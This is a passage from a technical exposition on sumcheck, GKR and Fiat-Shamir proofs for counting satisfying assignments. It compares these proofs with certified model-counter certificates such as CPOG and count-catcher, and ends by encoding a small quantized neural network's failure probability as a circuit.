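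Running the protocol twice does not solve this. A second run squares the soundness error when the verifier is interactive, but in a file with two consecutive runs, the prover can search for a lucky challenge in the first, keep it, and then search in the second, which only doubles its work. Using a larger prime is much more effective than adding a second run.

No prime is large enough to stop a prover with unlimited computing power. For $\varphi$ modulo 101, there are 10,201 polynomials of degree at most 2 whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. If the hash behaves randomly, about 100 of them agree with the true polynomial at their own challenge, so false proofs exist and the only protection is that they are hard to find. If no false proofs existed, the file would be a short certificate that a reader could check without randomness, and NP would equal coNP. Cryptographers use the term "argument"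 for a proof that is sound only against provers with bounded computing power.

### What is proved about the hash function

The main security proof uses the random-oracle model, which treats the hash function as a truly random function that the prover can evaluate only by asking for one value at a time. In this model, Choudhuri and colleagues prove that a prover who asks for $Q$ values gets a false claim accepted with probability at most

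$\dfrac{Qd}{p}$

where $d$ is the largest degree in any one variable. The prover needs at least one lucky challenge, and each hash gives one with probability at most $d/p$. For the 160-clause formula and the prime $2^{127} - 1$, a prover that computes $2^{80}$ hashes succeeds with probability at most about 9 in $10^{14}$.

The bound does not grow with the number of rounds. Other protocols can lose much more security. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs* explains that if an interactive protocol has $\mu$ challenges and soundness error $\varepsilon$, the error after the transform can be as high as about $Q^\mu \varepsilon$. The risk is greatest when the interactive protocol is safe only because a cheating prover must get lucky many times in a row, since a hash function lets the prover search for each lucky challenge separately. Sumcheck does not rely on repeated luck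 in this way, because even one lucky challenge is very unlikely.

The same argument shows that finding a second valid file for a true claim is just as hard. Choudhuri and colleagues use this to show that, in the random-oracle model, finding a Nash equilibrium is no easier than #SAT. They split the count into many small steps, each ending with a proof of the progress so far. The procedure takes more than $(d + 2)^n$ steps, so it would be a very slow way to produce a proof.

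A real hash function is a short public program, so the random-oracle proof does not apply to it directly. In *SNARGs for Bounded Depth Computations and PPAD Hardness from Sub-Exponential LWE*, Jawale, Kalai and colleagues construct hash functions that make the transform sound for sumcheck and GKR under the more standard assumption that attackers cannot solve Learning With Errors (LWE), even in sub-exponential time. LWE is the problem of finding secret numbers from linear equations that each contain a small random error.

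Their proof relies on a program that, given the true round polynomial, can quickly compute the challenges that would let a false one pass, by finding the roots of the difference between the two. The hash functions make it hard to find any message whose hash equals the output of such a program. The proof also requires a public random string that selects the hash functions and a prime whose bit length is at least a certain polynomial in the number of variables and the degree.

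Arnon and Yogev (2025) note in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* that constructions of this type are often too inefficient to use. Nearly all practical systems instead use an ordinary hash function and assume that the random-oracle proof still holds. Machine-checked proofs have begun to cover non-interactive verifiers too. Kim lists a Lean proof for a model of the verifier in the proof system Longfellow, which takes the circuit as trusted.

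### Circuits that compute the hash

In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that this assumption can fail. Their attack on the Fiat-Shamir version of a widely used type of GKR-based proof system makes the verifier accept false statements. It does not depend on a weakness in any particular hash function.

The attack requires a circuit that computes the Fiat-Shamir hash function. In the interactive protocol, the circuit is fixed before anyone knows the challenges, so its output cannot depend on them. With a hash function, a circuit can compute the challenges, so a dishonest prover that is free to choose the circuit can get a false output accepted. The random-oracle proof does not rule out this attack because it assumes that the circuit has no access to the oracle.

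The attack does not affect the interactive versions of sumcheck and GKR, because no circuit can compute coin flips that have not happened yet. It also does not work on a circuit unrelated to the hash. If the person who wants the count chooses the circuit, a dishonest prover cannot build the hash into it. A circuit with 1,000 gates would be too small to contain SHA-256 in any case, because the known circuits for it have tens of thousands. But these points rule out only the known attack, and the soundness of the file remains an assumption.

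Experts disagree about how much the result matters in practice. Arnon and Yogev find it alarming because some of the affected systems protect blockchains. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the result exciting in theory but does not expect it to lead to practical attacks, because the circuits are so contrived.

Khovratovich and colleagues suggested allowing only circuits that cannot compute the hash function. Arnon and Yogev consider this impractical for general-purpose systems, because those systems have to handle large circuits and hash functions are designed to be simple. They propose making the challenges harder to compute instead. The prover hashes its message to get a puzzle, solves the puzzle, and then hashes the message and the solution together to get the challenge. Solving the puzzle takes more steps than the circuit has gates, so the circuit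 cannot compute the challenge by itself. The file includes the solution, which the reader can check quickly.

Arnon and Yogev prove that this stops attacks of the known type in a model where the circuit can also query the random oracle. They prove it only for protocols with three messages and leave longer ones to future work, so the result does not yet apply to sumcheck, which has a challenge for every variable.

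### One long message and fresh coins

A Merlin-Arthur proof is a single message that the reader checks with coins flipped after the prover has written it. This makes it a publishable proof in Lund and colleagues' sense. Williams (2016), in *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur*, found such proofs for counts that are about $2^{n/2}$ long and sound against provers with unlimited computing power.

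This approach splits the $n$ variables into two equal halves, $x$ and $y$. Let $P(x, y)$ be the formula's polynomial. For each setting of $x$, the sum of $P(x, y)$ over all settings of $y$ is a partial count, and the $2^{n/2}$ partial counts add up to $N$. The reader could compute any one of them in about $2^{n/2}$ steps, but computing all of them would take $2^n$ steps.

The prover therefore sends all the partial counts as values of one polynomial:

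1. Number the settings of $x$ from 0 to $2^{n/2} - 1$. For each variable $x_j$, let $\Psi_j(t)$ be the polynomial of degree less than $2^{n/2}$ that gives the value of $x_j$ in setting number $t$.
2. Let $R(t)$ be the sum of $P(\Psi_1(t), \dots, \Psi_{n/2}(t), y)$ over all $y$. Its values at $0, 1, \dots, 2^{n/2} - 1$ are the partial counts.
3. The prover sends a polynomial $Q$, which should equal $R$.
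4. The reader picks a random number $r$ modulo $p$, computes $R(r)$ by adding up $2^{n/2}$ terms, and rejects if it differs from $Q(r)$.
5. Otherwise, the reader adds up $Q(0), Q(1), \dots, Q(2^{n/2} - 1)$ to get the count.

If $P$ has total degree $d$ in the variables $x$, then $R$ has degree less than $d2^{n/2}$. By the root bound, a wrong polynomial passes the check with probability less than $d2^{n/2}/p$.

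The formula $\varphi$ has three variables, so we can put $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the first part and $x_3$ in the second. The settings 00, 01, 10 and 11 get the numbers 0 to 3, and their partial counts are 0, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 4. The polynomials for the two variables are

$\Psi_1(t) = \dfrac{t(t-1)(7-2t)}{6}$

$\Psi_2(t) = t - t(t-1) + \dfrac{2t(t-1)(t-2)}{3}$

If the reader draws $r = 4$, these give $x_1 = -2$ and $x_2 = 8$. The polynomial of $\varphi$ is then 66 for $x_3 = 0$ and 22 for $x_3 = 1$, so $Q(4)$ must be 88. A prover that claims a count of 5 must send a different polynomial. Since $R$ has degree 9, the two polynomials agree for at most 9 of the 101 possible values of $r$.

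The method works for all Boolean formulas, because a fast conversion makes any formula shallow enough for its polynomial to have low degree. It also works for circuits whose depth grows more slowly than $n$, since these can be rewritten as formulas of size $2^{o(n)}$. For deeper circuits, the degree may be too large. The Tseitin encoding does not help, because it increases the proof's length to about $2^{(n+S)/2}$ for a circuit with $S$ gates, which is more than $2^n$ when $S > n$.

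### Message sizes for 40 variables

In the 160-clause formula, the first 20 variables occur 240 times, so $Q$ has degree less than $240 \times 2^{20}$, or about 252 million. Storing $Q$ with a 61-bit prime takes 1.9 gigabytes. If the prover sends the values of $Q$ at $0, 1, 2, \dots$ instead of its coefficients, the first values are the partial counts, and the reader only has to add them up. The whole check takes roughly two billion multiplications.

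Williams also describes versions with several rounds. With three rounds, the 40 variables form four groups of ten. The prover sends one polynomial for each of the first three groups, and the verifier sums over the $2^{10}$ settings of the last group without help. Putting every variable in its own group gives essentially the sumcheck protocol.

| Method | Prime | Prover sends | Verifier's work | Soundness error |
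|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive sumcheck | 61 bits | 4 kilobytes | thousands of operations | $2 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| Sumcheck with a hash function | 127 bits | 8 kilobytes | thousands of operations and 40 hashes | $9 \times 10^{-14}$ for $2^{80}$ hashes, in the random-oracle model |
| Williams, three rounds | 61 bits | 2.8 megabytes | millions of operations | $2 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| Williams, one message | 61 bits | 1.9 gigabytes | billions of operations | $1 \times 10^{-10}$ |

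Repeating the check does help with the single message, because the prover cannot predict the reader's random choices. Checking $Q$ at a second random point reduces the error to about $10^{-20}$.

At this size, the long proof saves the reader very little time, because by the earlier estimates one H100 GPU could count the satisfying assignments from scratch in about six seconds. The prover would also evaluate $P$ about $240 \times 2^{40}$ times, compared with $13 \times 2^{40}$ for the textbook sumcheck prover. For a similar formula with 60 variables, checking the proof would be far faster than the 100 days that counting takes on one GPU, but the file would be about 3 terabytes.

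A shorter message means more work for the reader. If the first part contains only $\ell$ variables, the message length is about $2^\ell$ and the check takes about $2^{n-\ell}$ steps. With $\ell = 10$, the file for the 160-clause formula shrinks to 0.9 megabytes, but the reader has to add up a billion terms.

In theory, the counting algorithms of October 2026 improve on this method for formulas with three-literal clauses, because they count in $2^{o(n)}$ steps without a prover. They do not cover formulas with clauses of unlimited length.

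### Can the reader do without coins?

The reader could check Williams's proof without randomness by comparing $Q$ and $R$ at more points than their degree, but this is no faster than enumeration because it takes about $2^{n/2}$ points with $2^{n/2}$ terms each. Williams shows that a deterministic comparison with a slightly smaller exponent would give written certificates that can be checked faster than enumeration for every circuit of depth $o(n)$. The Nondeterministic Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about certificates for unsatisfiable formulas, implies that no such certificates exist.

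In *From Proof Complexity to Circuit Complexity via Interactive Protocols*, Arteche, Khaniki and colleagues (2024) use another kind of one-message proof, in which the file contains a circuit that computes the sumcheck prover's replies. The reader chooses the challenges at random and runs the circuit on them. Such a file can be short for every formula only if polynomial-size circuits can solve #SAT. For a particular formula with small decision diagrams, the file could contain the diagrams and the program that computes CPCertify's messages from them. Arteche and colleagues also show how to remove the randomness if a certain function is hard for all circuits of subexponential size, even on average.

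## How does sumcheck compare with certificates from model counters?

A model counter is a program that computes the exact number of satisfying assignments of a formula, usually without trying them all. Some counters have tools that write a certificate, which a separate program can check without a prover or random challenges. These certificates can grow to terabytes, but tools have produced them for formulas with hundreds of variables, far more than a prover that goes through every input could handle.

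### How a model counter searches

Most model counters take a formula in conjunctive normal form. A circuit has to go through the Tseitin encoding first, which preserves the count.

Beyersdorff, Hoffmann and Kasche (2026), in *Proof Systems That Tightly Characterise Model Counting Algorithms*, describe the search behind many of the leading counters. The counter picks a variable, sets it to 0 and then to 1, counts the satisfying assignments of each simplified formula in the same way, and adds the two results. It also takes some shortcuts:

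- If the remaining clauses fall into groups that have no variables in common, it counts each group separately and multiplies the results.
- It stores its results in a cache and looks them up when the same remaining formula comes up again.
- It asks a SAT solver whether the remaining clauses are satisfiable, and gives up the branch if they are not.

Take the formula $(x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) \text{ AND } (x_1 \text{ OR } x_3 \text{ OR } x_4)$. If $x_1 = 1$, both clauses are true and the other three variables are free, which gives 8 satisfying assignments. If $x_1 = 0$, the clauses $x_2$ and $(x_3 \text{ OR } x_4)$ remain. They share no variables, so the counter multiplies their counts, 1 and 3. The total is $8 + 3 = 11$ of the 16 possible assignments.

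The record of this search is a circuit with four nodes:

$q = \text{NOT } x_3 \text{ AND } x_4$

$t = x_3 \text{ OR } q$

$p = \text{NOT } x_1 \text{ AND } x_2 \text{ AND } t$

$r = x_1 \text{ OR } p$

The last node, $r$, is the output. Here the AND nodes are products, the OR nodes are sums, and the whole circuit is a decision-DNNF (decision decomposable negation normal form). Unlike a BDD, it can test different variables in different branches and keep independent parts of the formula separate.

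The cache lets several branches share a node. *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2025) gives an example formula that requires $x_3 = x_4$ whether $x_1$ is 0 or 1. The counter works out this condition once, and both branches use the same node.

### Reading the count off the circuit

To find the count, we give each node the fraction of inputs on which it outputs 1. Each variable or negated variable gets 1/2. The arguments of a product share no variables, so they are independent and we multiply their fractions. The two arguments of a sum are never both 1, so we add their fractions. In the example, $q$ gets 1/4, $t$ gets 3/4, $p$ gets $1/2 \times 1/2 \times 3/4 = 3/16$, and $r$ gets 11/16.

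Multiplying probabilities doesn't work on the original formula, because both clauses contain $x_1$. The clauses are true with probabilities 3/4 and 7/8, and their product, 21/32, would mean that 10.5 of the 16 assignments satisfy the formula.

Bryant and colleagues show that the same pass through the circuit works with other weights. If $x_i$ has weight $w_i$ from a finite field and its negation has weight $1 - w_i$, the value at the output node is the multilinear extension at $(w_1, \dots, w_n)$. At the point $(2, 3, 4, 5)$, for example, $q$ is $-15$, $t$ is $-11$, $p$ is 33 and $r$ is 35. A model counter's circuit therefore works as well as a BDD for evaluating the multilinear extension. But a sumcheck prover also has to send polynomials that depend on how the formula or the individual gates are written, so the circuit alone is not enough.

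### The CPOG certificate

The circuit alone does not prove that the count is correct, because a counter with a bug could produce a circuit for a different function. *count-catcher* (Fichte and Szeider, 2026) lists several published counts that turned out to be wrong, including a 1996 count of the closed knight's tours on a chessboard, which Brendan McKay corrected a year later.

Bryant and colleagues designed a certificate format called CPOG, for certified partitioned-operation graph. A CPOG file contains the circuit and a proof that it is equivalent to the formula. A checker must verify that the circuit is well formed, that the formula implies the circuit, and that the circuit implies the formula.

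The validity check ensures that fractions can be multiplied at the products and added at the sums. In the example, the arguments of $p$ use the variables $x_1$, $x_2$ and $\{x_3, x_4\}$, which do not overlap. The arguments of $r$ cannot both be 1 because $p$ contains NOT $x_1$, and those of $t$ cannot both be 1 because $q$ contains NOT $x_3$. If the counter had written $t = x_3 \text{ OR } x_4$, the circuit would still compute the right function. But $x_3$ and $x_4$ can both be 1, so adding their fractions would give 1 for $t$, 3/4 for $r$ and a wrong count of 12.

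The forward check shows that every satisfying assignment of the formula makes the circuit output 1. Suppose an assignment satisfies both clauses but $r = 0$. Then $x_1 = 0$ and $p = 0$, and the first clause requires $x_2 = 1$. Since $p = 0$, $t$ must be 0, so $x_3 = 0$ and $q = 0$. The second clause then requires $x_4 = 1$, but this makes $q = 1$, a contradiction. Each step uses a single clause, either from the formula or from the Tseitin encoding of a node. The file lists these clauses in order, so the checker never has to search. Longer proofs first derive intermediate clauses in the same way.

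The reverse check shows that whenever the circuit outputs 1, every clause is true. Fichte and Szeider check this from the bottom up. A literal implies a clause if the clause contains it, a product implies a clause if at least one of its arguments does, and a sum implies a clause if both of its arguments do. For the clause $(x_1 \text{ OR } x_3 \text{ OR } x_4)$, $q$ implies it because of $x_4$, $t$ because of $x_3$ and $q$, $p$ because of $t$, and $r$ because of $x_1$ and $p$. Their checker tests 63 clauses at once by giving each clause its own bit in a machine word.

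Combined with the validity check, the forward check gives an upper bound on the formula's count, and the reverse check gives a lower bound. The reverse check is easy and takes time at most proportional to the circuit's size times the formula's size. The forward check is coNP-complete for arbitrary circuits of this kind, so the program that writes the certificate has to find a proof, often using a SAT solver.

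### MICE and other formats

Capelli proposed the first certificate format for counting, kcps, in *Knowledge compilation languages as proof systems* (2019). A kcps certificate is a circuit in which every branch that ends in 0 is labeled with a clause that is false on that branch. Fichte, Hecher and Roland introduced MICE in *Proofs for Propositional Model Counting*. A MICE certificate is a list of claims, each giving the number of satisfying assignments for some of the clauses with some of the variables fixed. Simple rules combine earlier claims into larger ones.

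*The Relative Strength of #SAT Proof Systems* (Beyersdorff, Fichte and colleagues, 2024) proves that any certificate in the older kcps and MICE formats can be converted quickly into a CPOG certificate. Some formulas have short kcps certificates but only exponentially long MICE certificates, and for other formulas the reverse is true.

Beyersdorff, Hoffmann and Kasche found that MICE also needs exponentially long certificates for some formulas that existing counters could handle quickly if they chose the variables well. MICE has no rule that corresponds to the counters' cache. With such a rule, the shortest certificate is as long as the shortest run of the counter, up to a polynomial factor.

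Chede, Chew and Shukla (2024) designed a stronger format, CLIP. Its certificates contain a circuit that computes the number of satisfying assignments up to any point in the list of assignments, along with a proof that the circuit is correct. CLIP can express any certificate in the other three formats without making it much longer, but it is much more powerful than current counters need.

Capelli found formulas of length proportional to $n$, with only two variables per clause and no negations, for which every decision-DNNF circuit is exponentially large. Every kcps certificate for these formulas is therefore exponentially long, and so are the CPOG certificates that current tools generate. For a formula with $m$ such clauses, a sumcheck prover would send at most $n + 2m$ numbers, although computing them could still take exponential time.

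### Tests on competition formulas

Bryant and colleagues tested their tools on 180 formulas from the 2022 Model Counting Competition. The counter D4 solved 123 of them within 4,000 seconds each, and the tools produced and checked complete certificates for 111 of these. For seven more, the tools proved only the reverse implication, which shows that the true count is at least as high as D4's.

Producing and checking a certificate took a median of 12.5 times, and up to 177 times, as long as running D4. Some certificate files were larger than 150 gigabytes. The BDD-based sumcheck prover blic had an overhead of only 2.8 times, but it was tested on a different set of formulas that suited BDDs. Bryant and colleagues never saw D4 produce a wrong result in thousands of runs.

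They did find a flaw in the certificates of an older system, CD4, which was a median of 7.8 times faster than theirs. Its checker accepted new clauses as long as they kept the formula satisfiable, even if they changed the count. For example, over three variables, $(x_1 \text{ OR } x_3)$ has six satisfying assignments. The checker would let a counter add the clause $(x_2 \text{ OR NOT } x_3)$, which leaves four. A faulty or malicious counter could therefore have certified a wrong count. The fix is to allow only clauses that follow from the existing ones.

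CPOG had a loophole of its own, which its designers found while proving the format sound in Lean. They also wrote a checker in Lean and proved it correct. On all but the smallest problems, the verified checker took a median of 3.5 times as long as their unverified C checker.

*Certifying Projected Knowledge Compilation* (Bryant, Tan and Heule, 2025) extends this approach to circuits in which assignments that differ only in certain variables count as one.

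### From certificates to Lean theorems

Fichte and Szeider's tool, count-catcher, turns a CPOG certificate into a Lean theorem that a formula has exactly $N$ satisfying assignments. Users can also prove in Lean that these assignments correspond one to one with the objects they want to count. Together, the two results prove that there are exactly $N$ objects, which rules out an undetected mistake in translating the problem into a formula.

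In October 2026, count-catcher produced theorems for 96 of the same 180 competition formulas, from certificates of up to 33.9 gigabytes. The largest proven count has 1,681 digits. D4 ran out of time on 57 formulas, and the program that writes the certificates failed on another 26. The remaining formula had a certificate of 126.9 gigabytes, which Lean could not check within an hour. With more time to write certificates, the number of theorems rose to 104.

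Fichte and Szeider also ran the unverified C checker on 91 certificates, and it reported the wrong count for 7 of them. In one case, it gave 8,281,581,627,129,036,755 instead of 8,281,581,627,129,350,099, an error of about 4 parts in $10^{14}$ that no practical amount of sampling would have revealed. The checker stores large numbers in blocks of nine decimal digits. When it cancelled factors of 2 or 5, it tested only the last block, which can be divisible by a power of 2 or 5 that does not divide the whole number. Changing one line fixed this. The verified checker gave the correct count every time, although its proof relied on two lemmas that nobody had proved. Fichte and Szeider supplied direct proofs that made these lemmas unnecessary.

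Their largest result is that there are 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 Latin squares of order 8, which are $8 \times 8$ grids in which each of eight symbols appears once in every row and column. The proof combines 737 separate counts, whose certificates take up 7.9 terabytes. D4 needed about 10 hours of computing time for the counts, but writing the certificates took 135 hours and checking them in Lean took 90.

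Lean's kernel, the small program that normally checks its proofs, is too slow to check such certificates. For the domino tilings of a $4 \times 4$ board, the check took 24 seconds in the kernel and 16 milliseconds in compiled code. Count-catcher therefore uses compiled code, so its theorems also depend on Lean's compiler and runtime system.

### Sumcheck and certificates side by side

The formula for the Latin squares has 512 variables, one for each cell and symbol. If a separate clause rules out each conflicting pair, every variable occurs in 24 clauses. A sumcheck prover would then send 12,800 numbers, or about 830 kilobytes with the prime $2^{521} - 1$, and the verifier would need less than a second. But the textbook prover would have to add up $2^{512}$ terms before it could send the first message.

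| | Interactive sumcheck | CPOG certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Size | kilobytes to megabytes, always polynomial in the circuit's size | a few kilobytes to terabytes, exponential in the worst case |
| Checking time | milliseconds to about a second | seconds to days, growing with the file |
| Certainty | a false count passes with a tiny probability, such as $10^{-15}$ | a correct checker never accepts a false count |
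| Trusted software | a short verifier program and a source of random numbers | the checker, or Lean with its compiler and runtime if the checker is verified |
| Interaction | one challenge per round, and the run convinces only the verifier who drew them | none, and anyone can check the file later |
| Who bears the cost | almost entirely the prover, whose work is about 100,000 times that of counting with GKR, or a few times with BDDs | both sides, since the reader has to store and process the whole file |
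| Feasible instances | any circuit with up to about 40 inputs, or more if every gate has a small BDD | formulas with hundreds or thousands of variables, if they split into parts or repeat themselves |

Taking the challenges from a hash function would remove the interaction from sumcheck, but soundness would then depend on the hash function.

### When to use which

A certificate is usually the better choice if the counter can produce one that the reader can store and check. It has no random error, and each reader can check it without trusting the others. Of the two, only a certificate works when the count has to serve as a step in a formal proof. An accepted sumcheck run cannot become a Lean theorem about the count, because a false count could also have passed. Fichte and Szeider, for example, use 42 certified counts to prove that there are 12,172 essentially different triangle-free graphs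 on ten vertices.

Sumcheck with a GKR prover suits circuits that have few inputs and little structure. If a circuit mixes its inputs as thoroughly as a hash function does, a model counter finds almost no subproblems to split off or reuse, and its certificate can become as large as a list of all input assignments. The GKR prover's work depends on the number of inputs and gates, whatever the circuit computes.

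However, by the earlier estimates, a reader with a GPU could redo the count for a circuit with 40 inputs and 10,000 gates in about two minutes. The proof is worthwhile only if the reader has far less computing power or the circuit has more inputs, though with more inputs the proof also takes more computation.

When the BDDs stay small, a sumcheck prover such as blic suits readers with little storage or computing power. Couillard and colleagues note that written proofs for hard satisfiability problems can take up petabytes, which many readers could not download.

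The two methods could also be combined. GKR was designed for computations like checking a certificate, so a prover could check a file of several terabytes and then prove to a weaker verifier that it passed. The verifier would still have to read the whole file once to evaluate its multilinear extension at a random point. To avoid this, the prover would have to commit to the file cryptographically, and the result would then depend on the security of that commitment.

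## How would a small network's failure probability be put into the protocol?

To apply the protocol to a neural network, we need a circuit, called the failure predicate, that takes the network's input and outputs 1 exactly when the network violates its specification. The probability that this circuit outputs 1 on a uniformly random input is the network's failure probability.

### Fixing the inputs and the arithmetic

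The set of inputs must be finite. If a network reads $d$ features of $q$ bits each, the circuit has $n = dq$ input bits. Five 8-bit sensor readings give $n = 40$.

The arithmetic must determine every output bit. Many descriptions of networks use real numbers, but the programs that run them round. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, define a layer of a quantized network, which computes only with short fixed-point numbers, as follows:

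$s_i = \sum_j w_{ij}x_j + b_i$

$y_i = \max(0, \min(2^N - 1, \lfloor s_i/2^k \rfloor))$

Here $w_{ij}$ are the weights, $b_i$ is a constant called the bias, $k$ is the number of low bits that the layer drops, and $N$ is the width of the output in bits. The step that replaces negative values with 0 is ReLU, a common activation function. With $k = N = 8$ and integer weights, a sum of 1,000 gives the output 3, a sum of $-50$ gives 0, and a sum of 100,000 gives 255.

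Such details can decide whether a network meets its specification. Henzinger and colleagues cite a network that satisfies or violates the same specification depending on the precision of the arithmetic, so a proof about the real-valued version does not carry over. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) defines fixed-point arithmetic by its total number of bits, its number of fractional bits, a rounding rule and an overflow rule, and applies both rules after every operation. The order of additions therefore matters. For example, if numbers are 8-bit signed integers and sums above 127 are replaced by 127, $(100 + 100) - 100$ is 27, but $100 + (100 - 100)$ is 100. The circuit must therefore add in the same order as the program that runs the network.

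Networks that use floating-point numbers sometimes behave like exact integer networks, and *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for this. If all the terms of a neuron's sum are multiples of one power of two, and their absolute values add up to at most $2^{24}$ times that power, standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic computes every partial sum exactly, in any order, as long as the numbers stay within the format's range. With five 8-bit inputs and integer weights of at most 127, the products add up to at most $5 \times 127 \times 255 = 161{,}925$, far below the limit of about 16.8 million. The condition fails for weights such as 0.01, which are not short binary fractions, and the theorem does not cover the lower-precision modes of some graphics processors.

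In a binarized neural network, every weight is 1 or $-1$ and every neuron outputs a single bit. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, write each neuron as a test of whether at least $k$ of its inputs are 1, after negating the inputs with weight $-1$. Real-valued parameters disappear in this form. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, give the example of a neuron that reads three values of $\pm 1$ with sum $s$ and outputs 1 if

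$0.8(s - 2 + 0.37) + 2 \geq 0$

The sum can only be $-3$, $-1$, 1 or 3, and the condition holds for 1 and 3. The neuron therefore outputs 1 exactly when at least two of its three inputs are positive, which makes it a majority vote.

### Writing the specification as a circuit

A typical specification says that if the input satisfies a condition $A$, the output must satisfy a condition $B$. If $f$ is the network, the failure predicate is

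$F(x) = A(x) \text{ AND NOT } B(f(x))$

The output condition often compares two scores, for example to check that class 1 scores higher than class 2. Henzinger and colleagues reduce any such linear inequality to a single bit by adding a neuron that computes the difference between the two sides. The sign bit of that difference shows whether the inequality holds.

Some specifications compare two runs of the network. A fairness rule might require that changing an applicant's gender not change the decision. The failure predicate then contains two copies of the network, which receive the same values for all other features, and it outputs 1 if the copies disagree. If gender is a single bit, one copy gets 0 and the other gets 1. The circuit has twice as many gates but one fewer input bit.

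### A complete run for one neuron

Suppose the whole network is the majority neuron with three input bits, and the specification requires the output to equal $x_1$. The network fails when the other two bits both differ from $x_1$, which happens on the inputs 011 and 100. The failure count is therefore 2 out of 8, and the failure probability is 1/4.

The failure predicate is the XOR of the majority $M$ and $x_1$. XOR outputs 1 if its two inputs differ, and its polynomial is $a + b - 2ab$. With the majority polynomial from the three-sensor example,

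$M = x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 - 2x_1x_2x_3$

the predicate becomes $M + x_1 - 2Mx_1$, which has degree 2 in $x_1$. Replacing $x_1^2$ with $x_1$ changes nothing on bits and leaves

$F(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_1 + x_2x_3 - x_1x_2 - x_1x_3$

The prime must be larger than 8, so 101 will do. The honest prover claims that the count is 2.

In round 1, the prover sums $F(T, x_2, x_3)$ over the four settings of $x_2$ and $x_3$, gets $4T + 1 - 2T - 2T = 1$, and sends the constant polynomial 1. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 2, as required. Each value is 1 because one failure has $x_1 = 0$ and the other has $x_1 = 1$. The verifier draws the challenge 5, and the next claim is 1.

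In round 2, the prover sends $5 - 9T$. The values at 0 and 1 are 5 and $-4$, which add up to 1. The verifier draws 7 and computes $5 - 63 = -58$, which is 43 modulo 101.

In round 3, the prover sends $2T - 30$. Its values at $T = 0$ and $T = 1$ are $-30$ and $-28$, which add up to $-58$. The verifier draws 11, where the polynomial equals $-8$, or 93 modulo 101.

The verifier then evaluates the failure polynomial itself:

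$F(5, 7, 11) = 5 + 77 - 35 - 55 = -8$

This is 93 again, so it accepts.

To hide the failures, a prover would claim a count of 0. It could first send the polynomial $1 - 2T$, whose values at 0 and 1 sum to 0, but this agrees with the true message only at $T = 0$. Since $F$ has degree 1 in each variable, no strategy succeeds with probability above 3/101. With the prime $2^{61} - 1$, the limit is about $1.3 \times 10^{-18}$.

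### Counting the gates of a five-input network

Suppose a network takes five 8-bit numbers as input, including a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle, and controls whether the car brakes. It has one hidden layer of eight neurons that follow the quantized definition above, with $k = N = 8$. One output neuron adds up their weighted outputs, and the car brakes unless the result is negative. All weights are whole numbers from $-127$ to 127. Under the specification, the car must brake whenever the speed reading is higher than the distance reading.

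If XOR counts as one gate, adding two $n$-bit numbers takes $5n - 3$ gates, according to *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025). An 8-bit addition therefore takes 37 gates.

The weights are constants, so multiplying by one means adding a few shifted copies of the other number. For example, $5x$ is $x + 4x$, and shifting a number takes no gates. A weight with $j$ ones in binary needs $j - 1$ additions of 8 bits. A random 7-bit magnitude has 3.5 ones on average, so a multiplication takes about 92.5 gates on average. If the weights were inputs, an 8-bit multiplication would take 64 AND gates and seven additions, or 323 gates.

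Each neuron in the hidden layer adds five products and a bias, and the sum fits in 19 bits, including the sign, if the bias is at most 100,000 in absolute value. To subtract a product, the circuit inverts the product's 15 bits, and the remaining correction is a constant that goes into the bias.

ReLU and rounding take only 18 gates per neuron. The circuit drops the lowest eight bits without using any gates. One OR gate then detects whether the result is above 255, and eight more OR gates set the output to 255 if it is. A NOT gate and eight AND gates set the output to 0 if the sum was negative.

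| Part of the circuit | Number | Gates each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer, multiplications | 40 | 92.5 | 3,700 |
| Hidden layer, 19-bit additions | 40 | 92 | 3,680 |
| Hidden layer, inverted products | 20 | 15 | 300 |
| Hidden layer, ReLU, rounding and clipping | 8 | 18 | 144 |
| Output neuron, multiplications | 8 | 92.5 | 740 |
| Output neuron, 20-bit additions | 8 | 97 | 776 |
| Output neuron, inverted products | 4 | 15 | 60 |
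| Comparing speed and distance, and combining with the decision | 1 | 38 | 38 |

The failure predicate has about 9,400 gates, 98% of which are used for multiplication and addition. With the Tseitin encoding and the prime $2^{61} - 1$, the protocol takes about 9,500 rounds. The prover sends about 290 kilobytes, and the soundness error is at most about 1.2 in $10^{14}$.

Binarized neurons are much smaller. *Smaller Circuits for Bit Addition* (2025) describes circuits that add $n$ bits with at most $5n$ gates, or roughly $4.5n$ with better building blocks. A neuron that reads all 40 input bits therefore needs about 200 gates, plus a few to compare the sum with the threshold. A binarized network with about as many gates as the braking network could have 40 hidden neurons instead of eight.

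A logic gate network needs no translation, because its neurons are two-input gates. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025), Kresse, Yu and colleagues train such networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates each. The last layer has a block of output bits for each class, and the network predicts the class whose block has the most ones. With 300 gates per layer and two classes, counting the ones takes up to 1,500 gates, more than the 900 in the network itself.

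### Linear layers and ReLU in field arithmetic

The GKR protocol also works for circuits whose gates add and multiply field elements. A hidden neuron's weighted sum then takes five multiplications and five additions instead of about 960 Boolean gates. The prime only has to be more than twice the largest possible sum, so that negative numbers, which wrap around to the top of the field, stay distinct from positive ones.

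Sumcheck is particularly efficient for large layers. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) applies it to a matrix product $C = AB$, which covers a linear layer on many inputs at once. A claim about one value of the multilinear extension of $C$ becomes a claim about the sum

$\tilde{C}(r, r') = \sum_k \tilde{A}(r, k)\,\tilde{B}(k, r')$

The polynomial has degree 2, and a layer with 1,024 inputs needs only ten rounds.

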